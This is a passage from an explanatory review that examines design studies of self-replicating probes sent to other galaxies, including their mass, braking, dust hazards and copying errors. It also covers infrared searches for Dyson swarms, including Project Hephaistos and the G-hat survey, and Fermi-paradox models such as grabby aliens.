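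Lloyd's rate also requires all of the kilogram's rest energy to drive the switches. The chemical bonds in a kilogram of diamond hold about 6 × 10^7 joules, less than a billionth of that energy. Even fusing deuterium with tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen, releases only about 0.4% of the fuel's rest energy. Most of the remaining energy is in the mass of protons and neutrons, and releasing it would destroy the matter the computer is made of.

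Heat also limits machines that erase bits. Sandberg considers a cubic centimetre holding 10^12 molecular switches, only about one for every 200 billion atoms. If each switch erased a bit 10^15 times per second, the cube would give off 2.8 megawatts of heat, enough to vaporise it, even at the Landauer limit. Designers can use fewer switches, run them more slowly or erase less often. Zeus, for example, erases only about 26 million bits per second per kilogram.

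Denser matter could switch faster. Nuclear reactions take about 4 × 10^-24 seconds, so a computer made of nuclear matter might run hundreds of millions of times faster than a molecular one. But large amounts of matter at nuclear density are known only in neutron stars, where gravity holds it together. Nobody knows whether nuclear matter can form the stable structures that a computer needs.

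## Design studies: self-replicating probes to other galaxies

A swarm of collectors around the Sun would produce enough power to launch probes to other galaxies. Each probe would have to stop at its destination and build another swarm. Armstrong and Sandberg designed such a probe on paper and calculated that six hours of the Sun's output could launch enough of them to reach 760 million galaxies. The energy calculation holds up, but the design has two doubtful parts, which are the 30-gram factory each probe carries and the fuel the probe needs to stop after a flight that may last billions of years.

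### From von Neumann's constructor to Tipler's argument

The mathematician John von Neumann designed a machine that could build a copy of itself, using a constructor and a tape of coded instructions. *Copying versus self-construction in cellular automata* (2026) describes the constructor as a machine that can build any other machine in its environment from a description. To reproduce, it follows the tape to build a second constructor, then copies the tape without interpreting it and attaches the copy to the new constructor. Because the machine both follows and copies the tape, the instructions don't need to contain a description of themselves.

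Von Neumann's machine was designed for an imaginary grid of cells. *A Self-Reproducing Interstellar Probe* (Freitas, 1980) gives the size of one version as a box of 80 by 400 cells with a tail of 150,000 more. The machine makes its parts by switching neighbouring cells into them, whereas a physical machine has to mine and refine material and shape it into parts.

People often call self-replicating spacecraft "von Neumann probes", but Freitas and Merkle (2004), in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, found no evidence that von Neumann ever discussed them. They trace the first suggestion in the scientific literature to Michael Arbib in 1974.

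Freitas made the first engineering study of a self-replicating probe. He adapted Daedalus, a British design for an uncrewed flight past Barnard's star, so that the probe could stop and reproduce. It would cruise at 12% of light speed and land a "seed" of 443 tonnes on a moon of a giant planet. The seed's robots would spend 500 years building a factory of 346,000 tonnes, with the total mass doubling about every 52 years. The factory would then produce one new probe every 500 years and fuel it with 10 million tonnes of fusion fuel from the planet's atmosphere.

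He also checked that the moon could supply the chemical elements needed. The factory would process 3,860 kilograms of rock per second, two thirds of it to get molybdenum, which makes up 11% of the probe's mass without fuel but less than two parts per million of the rock.

The physicist Frank Tipler used such probes to argue that humans are alone in the galaxy. One probe and its copies could fill the Milky Way in far less time than the galaxy has existed, yet none are here. He repeated the argument in *Intelligent Life in Cosmology* (2007). According to Kipping's *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture* (2026), Tipler also suggested that probes should have filled most of the universe, but never calculated how cosmic expansion would slow them.

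### Is 30 grams enough?

Armstrong and Sandberg call the self-copying payload the replicator, and the replicator plus its rocket the probe. They assume that engineers can eventually do anything that happens in nature, and that machines can do any task without supervision. Among natural replicators, an *E. coli* bacterium weighs 5 × 10^-16 kilograms, the smallest seeds weigh a millionth of a gram, and the smallest acorns weigh a gram. An acorn can grow into a solar-powered tree that makes more acorns. They allowed 30 grams for a replicator with an artificial intelligence and arms. Its data would add little mass, since a gram of DNA can hold about 9 × 10^20 bits.

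The comparison with an acorn shows that a small object can start something large, but an acorn grows in soil that other organisms have made and takes its carbon from the air. The replicator would start on bare rock in a vacuum and eventually have to refine metal and make electronics, mirrors, heat engines and launchers.

Engineers call a replicator "closed" if it can make every part of itself from local material. Borgue and Hein (2020), in *Near-Term Self-replicating Probes*, estimated that a small spacecraft using current and near-term technology could reproduce 70% of its mass. This would be useful in the solar system, where supply ships could bring the rest, but not in another galaxy. Even the 1% shortfall that would cripple the Mercury plan would be too much there, because the first square kilometre of collectors would weigh about 3,900 tonnes and each replicator would need to bring 1%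 of that, or 39 tonnes, as parts.

Ellery (2025), in *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System*, thinks large replicators are more feasible with current human abilities than microscopic ones. To achieve closure, he would use as few materials and manufacturing processes as possible and recycle the chemicals. Armstrong and Sandberg expected the replicator to land on an asteroid, but Ellery prefers a large moon. He argues that the necessary materials are spread over asteroids in different orbits and are hard to handle in almost no gravity. He thinks a replicator on a large moon could even build a simple nuclear reactor.

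A slow replicator would still work. Growing from 30 grams to 3,900 tonnes takes 27 doublings, which would take 1,400 years at Freitas's rate. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) suggests that robots building robots might double their numbers in months, and notes that duckweed doubles its mass in under two days. *Sustained Habitation Beyond Earth* (2026) calculates that one set of off-Earth manufacturing equipment would make 24.5 tonnes of parts a year, or 2.24 tonnes with slower printers, less sunlight and more rejected parts. If Freitas's machines slowed by the same factor, the 27 doublings would take about 15,000 years, which is still very short compared with a flight between galaxies. According to the same study, an unattended factory must also renew its precision hardware and measuring instruments, and a machine that cannot do this eventually stops, however fast it grows.

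As a fallback, Armstrong and Sandberg repeat their calculations for a replicator of 500 tonnes, based on Freitas's seed. They call this a reasonable upper limit because he made cautious assumptions. But Freitas assumed a tenfold improvement in manufacturing technology and said that his study was not a blueprint. Nobody has built a closed replicator of any size that can copy itself from raw rock.

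### Stopping

Equipment at home can launch the probe, but the probe has to carry whatever it needs to stop. A rocket must also carry the fuel that slows down the rest of its fuel, so the mass grows exponentially with speed:

launch mass = final mass × e^(artanh(v/c) / u).

Here v is the speed the rocket must lose, and u is the speed of the exhaust as a fraction of light speed. If the rocket turns a fraction η of its fuel's mass into energy, u = √(2η − η²).

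To stop from 80% of light speed, a fusion rocket needs a launch mass about 450,000 times its final mass. Deuterium-tritium fusion releases 0.375% of the fuel's rest energy, so η would be 0.00375 for pure fuel. Armstrong and Sandberg assume that 95% of the rocket is fuel, which lowers η to 0.00356 and gives u = 0.0843. Dividing artanh(0.8) = 1.099 by 0.0843 gives 13.0, the natural logarithm of the mass ratio. For a 30-gram replicator, the launch mass is 13.6 tonnes, which Armstrong and Sandberg round up to 15.

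| Speed to lose | Antimatter rocket | Fusion rocket | Fission rocket |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% of light speed | 0.079 kg | 20 kg | 31 tonnes |
| 80% | 0.21 kg | 13.6 tonnes | 32 million tonnes |
| 99% | 3.2 kg | 1.3 billion tonnes | 2.9 × 10^27 kg, more than Jupiter |

Armstrong and Sandberg chose fission for probes travelling at 50% of light speed, fusion for 80% and antimatter for 99%, and rounded the masses up to 35 tonnes, 15 tonnes and 5 kilograms respectively.

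The remaining 5% of the rocket is engine and structure, which the probe gradually feeds into its exhaust. This is difficult because the engine must become very small. When the fusion probe has shrunk to 60 grams, it is still moving at 6% of light speed. Its engine can then weigh only about 1.5 grams, whereas the engines on the last stage of Freitas's probe weigh 630 tonnes. A 500-tonne replicator avoids this problem because its rocket never gets so small.

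Armstrong and Sandberg call fission efficiency one of their least cautious assumptions. They assume that the rocket extracts 90% of the energy in its uranium-235, but say current reactor designs could extract a little over 50%. At 50%, each probe's launch mass rises from 31 tonnes to about 3,400 tonnes, though launching all the probes would still take only two days of the Sun's output. At 10%, each probe would weigh 3 × 10^16 kilograms, and together they would outweigh the Earth.

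A magnetic sail could save most of the fuel needed to stop by pushing against a galaxy's magnetic field, but Armstrong and Sandberg left it out to keep the design conservative. Sandberg (2018), in *Space races*, calculates that a perfect rocket with an exhaust of pure light would need a launch mass only 3.7 times its final mass to stop from 87% of light speed.

A probe could also carry no braking rocket and let cosmic expansion slow it. If launched at 99% of light speed, it would take about 130 billion years to slow to 1,000 kilometres per second, and by then it would be near the limit of its range. A probe bound for a nearer galaxy would have to launch more slowly to arrive gently. The "no rocket" version in Armstrong and Sandberg's energy table launches every probe at 99% of light speed, so most would pass through their targets at nearly light speed.

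### Why 40 copies per galaxy

At these speeds, even a speck of dust is dangerous. Armstrong and Sandberg assume that a probe can survive an impact of 800 kilojoules, about the energy of a grenade. At 99% of light speed, a grain a hundredth of a millimetre across carries that much energy. They leave out shielding and rely on spare copies of the probe.

A probe with cross-section A that flies a distance d sweeps out a tube of volume Ad. If each unit of volume contains ρ dangerous grains, the probe hits an average of Adρ grains, and its chance of avoiding them all is e^(−Adρ). On average, one in every e^(Adρ) copies arrives.

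They took A as one square centimetre and ρ as 2.8 × 10^-28 grains per cubic centimetre. The farthest galaxy is 4.09 gigaparsecs away, or 1.26 × 10^28 centimetres, so a probe would hit about 3.5 grains on average. Roughly one probe in 30 would arrive, and they rounded the number of copies up to 40. The paper mistakenly gives the distance in megaparsecs. At 4.09 megaparsecs, almost every probe would arrive and one copy would be enough.

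The same slip may explain their warning that ten times more large dust grains would make it hard to leave the Local Group. With the units corrected, 40 copies would still be enough to reach galaxies up to 1.4 billion light years away, which is about 5 million galaxies instead of 4 billion.

*Eternity in Six Hours* describes 40 copies of a probe as enough to guarantee an arrival, but at the greatest distance there is only about a 73% chance that at least one arrives. The odds are better for nearer galaxies. For probes launched at 50% or 80% of light speed, the same calculation gives fewer than two copies, so the design uses two.

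The cross-section is a bigger problem. At the density of water, a 5-kilogram probe with a cross-section of one square centimetre would be 50 metres long, and the 15-tonne fusion probe would be 150 kilometres long. Sandberg's later report helps heavy probes by making the largest impact a probe can survive proportional to its mass, at up to 66 megajoules per kilogram. Under that rule and the same dust model, a 15-tonne ball could make the trip at 80% of light speed with only two copies. A 5-kilogram ball at 99% would need about 3,000, which would lengthen the launch from about two hours to a week. The rule is generous because it assumes that the impact energy spreads through the whole probe.

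The thin gas between galaxies would also damage the probe, hitting it as a beam of protons at 99% of light speed. On the longest trips, gas at the average density of ordinary matter would deposit several hundred billion joules in each kilogram of exposed material, thousands of times the energy of the material's chemical bonds. *Interstellar communication. VII. Benchmarking inscribed matter probes* (2017) estimates that a craft at 99.5% of light speed would need ten metres of titanium in front of it. A column of titanium that long, with a cross-section of one square centimetre, weighs 4.5 kilograms, nearly as much as the entire antimatter probe. The replicator would therefore have to ride behind the fuel and use it as a shield.

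### Getting out of the Milky Way

There is far more dust inside a galaxy than between galaxies. *A Comment on "The Far Future of Exoplanet Direct Characterization"* (2010) estimates that dust near the Sun would wear away about 5 kilograms of shield per square metre over six light years at 10% of light speed. *Interstellar communication. VII* cites a figure of 0.1 millimetres of quartz per parsec (3.26 light years) at the same speed, which is about a tenth as much mass over the same distance.

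As a rough extrapolation, if erosion increases in proportion to the grains' energy, a probe climbing 300 light years out of the dusty part of the disc at 99% of light speed would lose 3 to 30 kilograms from each square centimetre of its front. The antimatter probe weighs only 5 kilograms. *Radiation conditions in relativistic interstellar flight* (2020) notes that nobody has fired grains of many atoms at such speeds in a laboratory, and that no theory describes the collision.

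Large dust grains are a separate risk. *The interaction of relativistic spacecrafts with the interstellar medium* (2016) found that a single grain bigger than 15 micrometres would destroy a gram-scale craft on its way to the nearest star system. Astronomers are unsure how common such grains are. *Direct Exoplanet Investigation using Interstellar Space Probes* (2017) concluded that the only ways to protect very light probes are to make them narrow and launch them in large numbers. Armstrong and Sandberg take the same approach.

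They concede that a direct launch from the Sun may be impossible, and suggest first moving a few thousand parsecs away from the galaxy. *Limits and Signatures of Relativistic Spaceflight* (Yurtsever and Wilkinson, 2015) puts the safe speed inside a galaxy at about 64% of light speed, because faster collisions between protons create new particles. A first stage at 10% of light speed would stay well below this limit and cover 3,000 parsecs in about 100,000 years.

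The staging point must have a star with enough solid material for a new swarm. Stars far above the disc are mostly poor in heavy elements. Ellery thinks replicators could use any star with at least a tenth of the Sun's proportion of these elements. Stars in the thick disc, an older layer that reaches farther from the galaxy's midplane, typically have a fifth. A suitable star should therefore exist, but the machines would have to dismantle a planet there before the main launch.

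### One launch for every galaxy

In most earlier studies, probes hop from star to star and build copies at each stop. Armstrong and Sandberg instead propose sending probes directly from one place to every reachable galaxy. In empty space, launching a probe at a given speed takes the same energy whether its target is near or far, though the longer trip takes more time. Each stop would also delay the probes while more galaxies move out of range.

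Each arriving replicator would dismantle a planet, build a swarm and launch probes at the stars of the galaxy it had reached. Two or three generations would then be enough to reach nearly every star there. Spreading from galaxy to galaxy in steps of a million light years would take more than 13,000 generations to reach the farthest ones, and each generation could introduce a copying error.

Slow probes may still benefit from a few stops, because relaunching can nearly double their range. Sandberg reports that one stop every billion years extends the range of a probe launched at 50% of light speed by 86%, almost as much as the 90% from continuous relaunching. Stopping this often requires dozens of generations of probes instead of two or three.

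The direct launch requires the kinetic energy of one probe multiplied by the number of galaxies and the number of copies sent to each. Armstrong and Sandberg assume that the launchers pass on half of the swarm's usable power, which leaves 6.3 × 10^25 watts.

| Way of stopping | Mass and speed at launch | Number of probes | Energy per probe (joules) | Sun's output needed, 30-gram replicator | Sun's output needed, 500-tonne replicator |
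|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission | 35 tonnes, 50% | 231 million | 4.9 × 10^20 | 1,780 seconds | 938 years |
| Fusion | 15 tonnes, 80% | 1.5 billion | 9.0 × 10^20 | 21,600 seconds | 11,400 years |
| Antimatter | 5 kg, 99% | 165 billion | 3.2 × 10^18 | 8,310 seconds | 4,390 years |
| No rocket | 1 kg, 99% | 165 billion | 5.5 × 10^17 | 1,430 seconds | 754 years |

The "six hours" figure comes from the fusion row. The antimatter figure includes the energy stored in the fuel but assumes no energy is wasted in making antimatter. In the last row, the paper prints 5.47 × 10^18 joules per probe, which is ten times too high, but the total uses the correct value. The last column multiplies each probe's mass by 17 million, the ratio of 500 tonnes to 30 grams.

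The energy needed depends strongly on the chosen speed. A fusion probe that only has to stop from 50% of light speed weighs 20 kilograms, so launching two to each galaxy within its range would take about one second of the Sun's output. With a 500-tonne replicator instead of the 30-gram one, it would take about 200 days, still far less than any figure in the last column. Energy would therefore not prevent the launch even if the 30-gram replicator is impossible.

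Mercury may not have enough uranium for one of the fission designs. Armstrong and Sandberg estimate that the planet contains about 3 × 10^15 kilograms of uranium. The 30-gram design needs 8 × 10^12 kilograms of uranium-235, about a third of what Mercury would have of that isotope. The 500-tonne version needs about 1.3 × 10^20 kilograms, 40,000 times as much as all the uranium on the planet, so the 938-year option in the table is not realistic.

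The six-hour figure measures the energy needed for the launches, not the time they would take. Launching all the fusion probes in six hours would mean firing 70,000 per second. The launches could be spread over centuries and lose few galaxies, because the number of reachable galaxies falls so slowly. The length of the launcher is a more serious difficulty. If a probe can withstand 10,000 times Earth's gravity, an electromagnetic track would have to be 600 million kilometres long, four times the distance from the Earth to the Sun, to bring it to 80% of light speed. Laser or particle beams would not need a track, and Armstrong and Sandberg mention both, but they do not design a launcher in detail.

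### Lasting for billions of years

Armstrong and Sandberg argue that a probe able to lie dormant between stars could do the same between galaxies. But Freitas's probe would take about 50 years to reach Barnard's star, and a probe travelling at 80% of light speed would take 25 million times as long to reach a galaxy a billion light years away.

Tritium has a half-life of 12 years, so none would survive the trip. This is easy to fix by using deuterium and helium-3, the fuel Freitas chose. Both are stable, and fusing them releases slightly more energy, though the probe would have to keep the helium from leaking away.

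The fission design has a more serious problem, because uranium-235 has a half-life of 704 million years. More than 99% of the galaxies within the probe's range are over a billion years' travel away, and after a billion years only 37% of the uranium-235 would remain. To stop using only the remaining fuel, the probe would need more than a thousand times the launch mass. It could instead carry uranium-238 or thorium, which decay much more slowly, and turn them into usable fuel on arrival, but it would need a breeder reactor as well as a rocket. The antimatter probe has to keep its fuel from touching ordinary matter for the whole flight.

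The replicator also has to restart on arrival. Armstrong and Sandberg assume that the probe can repair minor damage on the way, which requires power and working tools. If it stays completely inert, radiation damage builds up until it arrives. Zircon crystals on Earth have kept their structure for more than four billion years, which is some evidence that solid matter can last, but no seed or spore is known to have grown after even a billion.

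## Searches of the sky for large-scale conversion

Many stars are billions of years older than the Sun, so if a small probe can start converting a galaxy, someone may already have done it. Astronomers have looked for signs of such conversion in about 100,000 galaxies and around 5 million nearby stars, and have found no convincing case. This is weaker evidence that no one has done it than it sounds, because we would see an expansion close to the speed of light only shortly before it reached us.

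### What converted stars would look like

Because a Dyson swarm radiates as much power as it absorbs, its star would look dimmer in visible light and brighter in the infrared. Ellery puts the waste heat at 200 to 400 K, with the strongest emission at wavelengths of roughly 10 to 20 micrometres. A galaxy full of swarms would lose much of its starlight and gain a similar amount of infrared light.

Dust also produces an infrared excess, so an excess is only a reason to look closer. It absorbs starlight, warms up and glows in the infrared, and it surrounds young stars, dying stars and galaxies that are forming stars quickly.

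Most recent searches use data from WISE, a NASA space telescope that mapped the whole sky at 3.4, 4.6, 12 and 22 micrometres. These wavelengths are suited to detecting swarms with temperatures between about 100 K and 700 K. A shell at 30 K would radiate most strongly near 100 micrometres, a wavelength WISE could not detect.

### A hundred thousand galaxies

Griffith, Wright and colleagues (2015) reported the largest search for converted galaxies in *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies*. They examined about 100,000 galaxies close enough for WISE to see as more than points. The only earlier search in a refereed journal had covered 163. They modelled each galaxy as a population of old stars plus waste heat at 100 to 600 K, and calculated what share of the starlight would have to become waste heat to explain the galaxy's infrared light.

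No galaxy came out above 85%, and only 50 were above 50%. Those 50 are probably dusty galaxies forming stars very quickly, though the group did not check this rigorously. The estimates are upper limits because the model counts the glow of natural dust as waste heat.

Finding zero cases in 100,000 galaxies means, at 95% confidence, that fewer than about 3 in 100,000 are converted to this degree. The search constrains partial conversion much less. If a civilization used a tenth of a dusty spiral galaxy's starlight, its waste heat would be indistinguishable from the galaxy's natural glow.

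Griffith and colleagues also checked 1,732 radio detections of hydrogen gas for any with a bright infrared source but little or no visible starlight, as a fully converted galaxy would have at temperatures above about 150 K. They found none.

### Project Hephaistos

In *Project Hephaistos*, Suazo, Zackrisson and colleagues (2024) searched for partly built swarms around individual stars. They started with about 5 million stars within 1,000 light years and kept the 320,000 that WISE had detected at both 12 and 22 micrometres. They compared each star's brightness at visible and infrared wavelengths with 220,745 models of stars inside swarms that had temperatures of 100 to 700 K and blocked at least 10% of the starlight.

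About 11,000 stars fitted a model to within 0.2 magnitudes, or roughly 20% in brightness. The group removed stars in dusty nebulae with a neural network, rejected weak detections and stars with signs of a natural excess, and inspected the remaining images by eye. Seven candidates remained, all M dwarfs, which are small, cool stars.

Young stars often have warm dust discs, but Korn, Suazo and colleagues (2026), in the third *Project Hephaistos* paper, found that the candidates look like ordinary mature M dwarfs. The team also added three similar stars that had narrowly failed the signal-strength test.

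The other natural explanation was a dusty galaxy that happened to lie behind each star. WISE blurs a point of light over 6.5 arcseconds at 12 micrometres and 12 arcseconds at 22 micrometres, so it could easily merge a star with a galaxy that appears next to it. In *Background Contamination of the Project Hephaistos Dyson Spheres Candidates* (2024), Ren, Garrett and Siemion reported radio sources near three of the seven candidates. Sharper radio images later showed that the one near candidate G was an active galaxy in the background.

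James Webb Space Telescope observations settled two more cases. In the fourth *Project Hephaistos* paper, Zackrisson, Bik and colleagues (2026) found a distant galaxy about one arcsecond from candidate D and another beside candidate E. A swarm at the fitted temperature would lie within a hundredth of an arcsecond of its star, too close for the telescope to distinguish the swarm from the star. At 10 micrometres, the stars supply only about 10% and 20% of the light that WISE had attributed to them.

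Ren, Garrett and colleagues (2026), in *Archival Diagnostics for Potential Background Contaminants of Project Hephaistos Dyson Sphere Candidates*, checked the other candidates in older images. The table combines the results.

| Candidate | What astronomers have found |
|---|---|
| A | A radio source at almost the same position, which suggests a background galaxy |
| B | A radio source about 3 arcseconds away, where the infrared light is centred |
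| C | A faint galaxy 3.5 arcseconds away, close to the centre of the infrared light |
| D, E | Background galaxies about 1 arcsecond away, confirmed by the Webb telescope |
| F, I | No contaminating source so far |
| G | An active galaxy about 5 arcseconds away |
| H, J | Marginal signs of a background source |

F and I remain unexplained, but that is weak support for a swarm, because Ren and colleagues had also found no obvious contamination in the older images of D and E before those two were explained.

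The 2024 search had underestimated how often such alignments occur. Suazo and colleagues calculated that about 12 stars in a million should have a suitable galaxy within 3.25 arcseconds. They applied this rate to the roughly 200,000 stars that WISE had detected at the longer wavelengths, which gives two or three chance alignments. But light from a background galaxy can cause a star to be counted as detected at those wavelengths, so the rate should be applied to all 5 million stars. The result is about 60. Zackrisson and colleagues note that this figure is too high, because other steps in the search would reject many of the galaxies, but it makes seven false candidates unsurprising.

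The search covered only about 0.002% of the stars in the Milky Way. It also required each star to be visible, so it would have missed a complete swarm.

### The galaxies that could have reached us

The physicist Enrico Fermi is said to have asked where everybody is. Tipler's argument about self-replicating probes sharpened the question. *The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth* (Wiley, 2011) cites estimates that such probes would need 4 million to 300 million years to fill the Milky Way.

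Armstrong and Sandberg extended the question to other galaxies. They ran their probe calculation backwards to count the galaxies from which a coasting probe, launched at a given time in the past, could have reached us by now.

| Launch date | 50% of light speed | 80% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion years ago | 263,000 | 1.0 million | 1.9 million |
| 2 billion years ago | 2.6 million | 9.6 million | 17 million |
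| 5 billion years ago | 77 million | 245 million | 388 million |

Ord's higher density of galaxies would make the numbers about 2.5 times larger. Armstrong and Sandberg cite an estimate that 75% of the Milky Way's stars suitable for complex life are older than the Sun, which makes the early launch dates plausible.

This makes some explanations harder to believe, such as a shared reluctance to expand, which would have to hold for every group in every civilization across millions of galaxies. However, the table does not include how many of those galaxies ever had a civilization, and the number could be zero.

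### Why an empty sky is weak evidence

If an expansion starts at distance D and moves towards us at speed v, we see it begin after a time D/c and it arrives after D/v. The warning time is the difference, D/v − D/c. For an expansion that starts a billion light years away, this is a billion years at half light speed but only 10 million years at 99% of light speed.

In a simple model that ignores cosmic expansion, civilizations start spreading at random places and times, at a constant average rate. If their machines travel at speed v, a fraction (v/c)³ of the starting points whose light has had time to reach us would also have had time to send machines here. At 99% of light speed that fraction is 97%, which leaves only 3% where we could see something before the machines arrive.

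The same model gives the number of expansions an observer should see. If an average of N expansions have reached each place, the chance that a given place is still free is e^(−N), so N is 0.69 when half of the universe is free. The last column is N multiplied by the ratio of starting points we could see to starting points whose expansions could have reached us by now.

| Speed of expansion | Warning from a billion light years away | Starting points that would already have reached us | Most expansions we should expect to see if half the universe is taken |
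|---|---|---|---|
| 50% of light speed | 1 billion years | 12.5% | 4.9 |
| 80% | 250 million years | 51% | 0.7 |
| 99% | 10 million years | 97% | 0.02 |

Machines expanding at 99% of light speed could already have converted half the universe, and an observer in the other half would have only about a 2% chance of seeing any converted region. Seeing none is much stronger evidence against slow expansion than against fast expansion, provided that converted regions are bright enough to notice.

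Our own existence is also weak evidence about how common conversion is, because observers like us can arise only in unconverted regions if conversion destroys planets or prevents intelligent life from evolving on them. This selection effect does not apply to probes that would leave Earth alone, so their apparent absence from the solar system does count as evidence, though few people have looked for them. Ellery suggests checking the Moon for unusual isotope ratios left by nuclear reactors and for objects buried among asteroid deposits.

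Converted matter could also be hard to see. Reversible computers release little heat, and machines could store starlight or waste heat instead of radiating it. Under the aestivation hypothesis, the machines would be mostly dormant until the universe is colder. Armstrong and Sandberg add that nobody would notice a single swarm in a distant galaxy, and one swarm is enough to launch probes to every star there.

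### Expanding civilizations and "grabby aliens"

The physicist S. Jay Olson has developed the same reasoning for an expanding universe. *Expanding cosmological civilizations on the back of an envelope* (Olson 2018) uses two main inputs: the rate at which expanding civilizations appear over cosmic time and the speed at which most of them spread. Its formulas then give the number and apparent size of the regions we should see, the share of the sky they cover, and the share of the universe that civilizations have already filled. For some inputs, no civilization is visible beyond the Milky Way even though civilizations have filled a substantial part of the universe.

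The economist Robin Hanson and his colleagues used a similar model to explain why humans appeared so early in the universe's history. In *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (2021), they call a civilization "loud" if it expands fast, lasts long and visibly changes the space it occupies. Their simplest model of such civilizations is the "grabby aliens" model.

Hanson and colleagues argue that grabby civilizations will fill the universe early and leave no empty regions where later ones could evolve. Civilizations like ours must therefore appear before the universe fills. This would explain why we appeared so early, even though stars will shine for far longer than the universe has existed.

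The model has three inputs: how steeply the chance of advanced life rises with time, how often grabby civilizations appear, and how fast they spread. Hanson and colleagues think each can be estimated to within about a factor of four. From these they calculate how common grabby civilizations are, when they began, how large they would look in our sky, and how long until we see or meet them.

Errors of that size matter. In the simple model above, if half the universe is free, making expansions four times as frequent cuts the free share to 6%, and making them a quarter as frequent raises it to 84%. The argument also depends on humans having appeared surprisingly early. If planets around small, long-lived stars rarely produce intelligent life, humans' early appearance is less surprising and gives less reason to infer a deadline.

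### Perhaps nobody is there

Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018) argue in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* that an empty sky should not surprise us. People often estimate the number of civilizations by multiplying factors such as the number of planets and the chance that life begins on one. Using a single best guess for each factor usually gives a large number, but some factors are uncertain by many powers of ten.

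For example, suppose there are 10²² planets and the probability of life on each could be anywhere from 1 in 10³⁰ to 1, with every power of ten equally likely. The average number of inhabited planets is then more than 10²⁰, but only because a few optimistic possibilities dominate the average. There is still a 27% chance that the true probability is below 1 in 10²², in which case we should expect fewer than one inhabited planet. Using realistic ranges of uncertainty, Sandberg, Drexler and Ord found a substantial probability that there is no other intelligent life in the observable universe.

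Their explanation is the simplest, because it does not require all civilizations to behave alike or any unknown force to stop them.

### Quiet expansion

A newer proposal, *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (Ivliev, June 2026), combines rarity with machines that are hard to see. It argues that once a civilization has self-extending, AI-run industry in space, sending out small probes as backups takes too few resources to refuse. A 10-kilogram probe travelling at 1% of light speed carries 4.5 × 10¹³ joules, about as much energy as a large power station produces in half a day. Launching one a year would provide a probe for every star within 100 light years in 10,000 years, and probes at this speed could cross the galaxy in about 10 million years.

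Ivliev expects such machines to use little power, replicate slowly and leave planets intact, so infrared surveys would not find them. He infers from the lack of known artefacts in the solar system that no old civilization of this kind arose within reach of us.

The weak part of Ivliev's argument is the claim that expansion would stay quiet. He rejects the idea that every civilization refuses to expand, because a small minority with different values could fill a large region alone. But a minority that wants to convert stars could do the same, so his reasoning also undermines the idea that every expanding civilization stays quiet.

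### What the searches constrain

The infrared surveys limit only the product of two quantities: N, the average number of civilizations per galaxy that become able to convert that galaxy, and p, the chance that one of them does so in a way WISE could detect. When both are small, the result of Griffith and colleagues means that N × p is below about 3 in 100,000.

If a typical galaxy has had ten such civilizations, then p must be below about 3 in a million, and something almost always prevents conversion or hides it. The machines might be impossible to build or fail through copying errors, opponents might stop them, or their owners might not want to convert galaxies. Each of these would lower p, and we cannot tell from the surveys which ones apply. If only one galaxy in a million has ever had such a civilization, p could be 1 and the search would still have found nothing.

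Finding life that began independently on another planet could also help separate the two, because one of the steps towards a civilization would then look easier. Unless a later step in evolution turned out to be very hard, N would be larger, and the empty sky would be stronger evidence that something stops expansion.

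## Would the machines stop by themselves?

One possible reason no galaxy looks converted is that self-replicating machines break down before they get far. Copying errors could build up over generations until the machines no longer work. Their builders might also have designed them to stop.

### Kowald's error catastrophe

Kowald (2016), in *Why is there no von Neumann probe on Ceres?*, took the idea of an error catastrophe from cell biology. The ribosomes that build a cell's proteins contain proteins themselves, so they also build parts of the next ribosomes, and a faulty ribosome can produce faultier ones. In biologists' models, if accuracy falls below a certain threshold, errors grow with each generation until protein production collapses in an error catastrophe. Above the threshold, where living cells normally operate, the error rate settles at a steady level.

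An example shows why a threshold exists. Suppose each machine has one new fault plus some inherited from its parent. If it inherits half of its parent's faults, the number of faults per machine goes 1, 1.5, 1.75 over successive generations and never exceeds 2. If each of the parent's faults causes 1.1 faults in the copy, the number goes 1, 2.1, 3.3 and passes 100 in the 26th generation.

Kowald argues that probes face the same problem, because the machines that cut, weld and weigh their parts have limited accuracy. In his model, each copy works only a fraction q as well as its parent, so after n generations

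S = qⁿ and T = k / (S − S_d),

where S is how well the probe works compared with the original and T is the time it takes to build a copy. S_d is the level at which copying fails altogether, and k sets the overall speed.

He assumed that each copy loses 5% of its parent's function, that a probe fails at 10% of the original function, and that the first copy takes about 500 years to build. With stars 5 light years apart and flights of 500 years, the probes cover the first 100 light years in 29,000 years and the next 100 in 114,000. They never get beyond 225 light years, because their function falls to 10% after 45 generations. Without the losses, they would reach that distance in 45,000 years.

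Any value of q below 1 leads to collapse, so the model assumes its own conclusion. Kowald defends this assumption by arguing that sensible builders would choose a probe with q below 1. With limited resources and lifespans of a few thousand years at most, they would care more about fast results from nearby stars than about endless copying. Copying is slow if the parts are so poor that the factory runs badly, or if the factory has to inspect and reject a lot of parts. The fastest design lies in between, and Kowald places it below the accuracy needed to avoid an error catastrophe.

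Kowald sketched this curve without calculating it, and his argument doesn't show which side of the threshold the fastest design would fall on. The claim about motives also fails for anyone who wants to convert distant galaxies, because that takes probes that can keep copying themselves. Kowald concedes that such a probe is possible, and a single builder with long-term aims would be enough to launch one.

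### How many copies in a row

The losses matter less when there are fewer generations of copies. The table uses Kowald's 10% threshold to show how much function each copy could lose before a plan failed. The second row is from Barlow's *Galactic exploration by directed self-replicating probes* (2012).

| Plan | Copies in a row | Largest loss per copy |
|---|---|---|
| Kowald's hops of 5 light years, out to 225 light years | 45 | 5% |
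| Barlow's hops of up to 100 light years across the Milky Way | About 1,000 | 0.23% |
| Hops of a million light years to the farthest reachable galaxies | 13,000 | 0.018% |
| Direct launch to every galaxy, then up to three generations inside each | 4 | 44% |

Direct launch therefore almost removes the problem between stars, but not inside each factory. A 30-gram seed has to double 27 times to reach the mass of its first square kilometre of solar collectors. If the newest machines always built the next batch, and each batch lost 5% of the previous batch's function, the factory would end up with 25% of its original function and its offspring would fail in the next star system. The factory could avoid this by making its most precise tools early and using them to build the rest.

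### Protecting the blueprint

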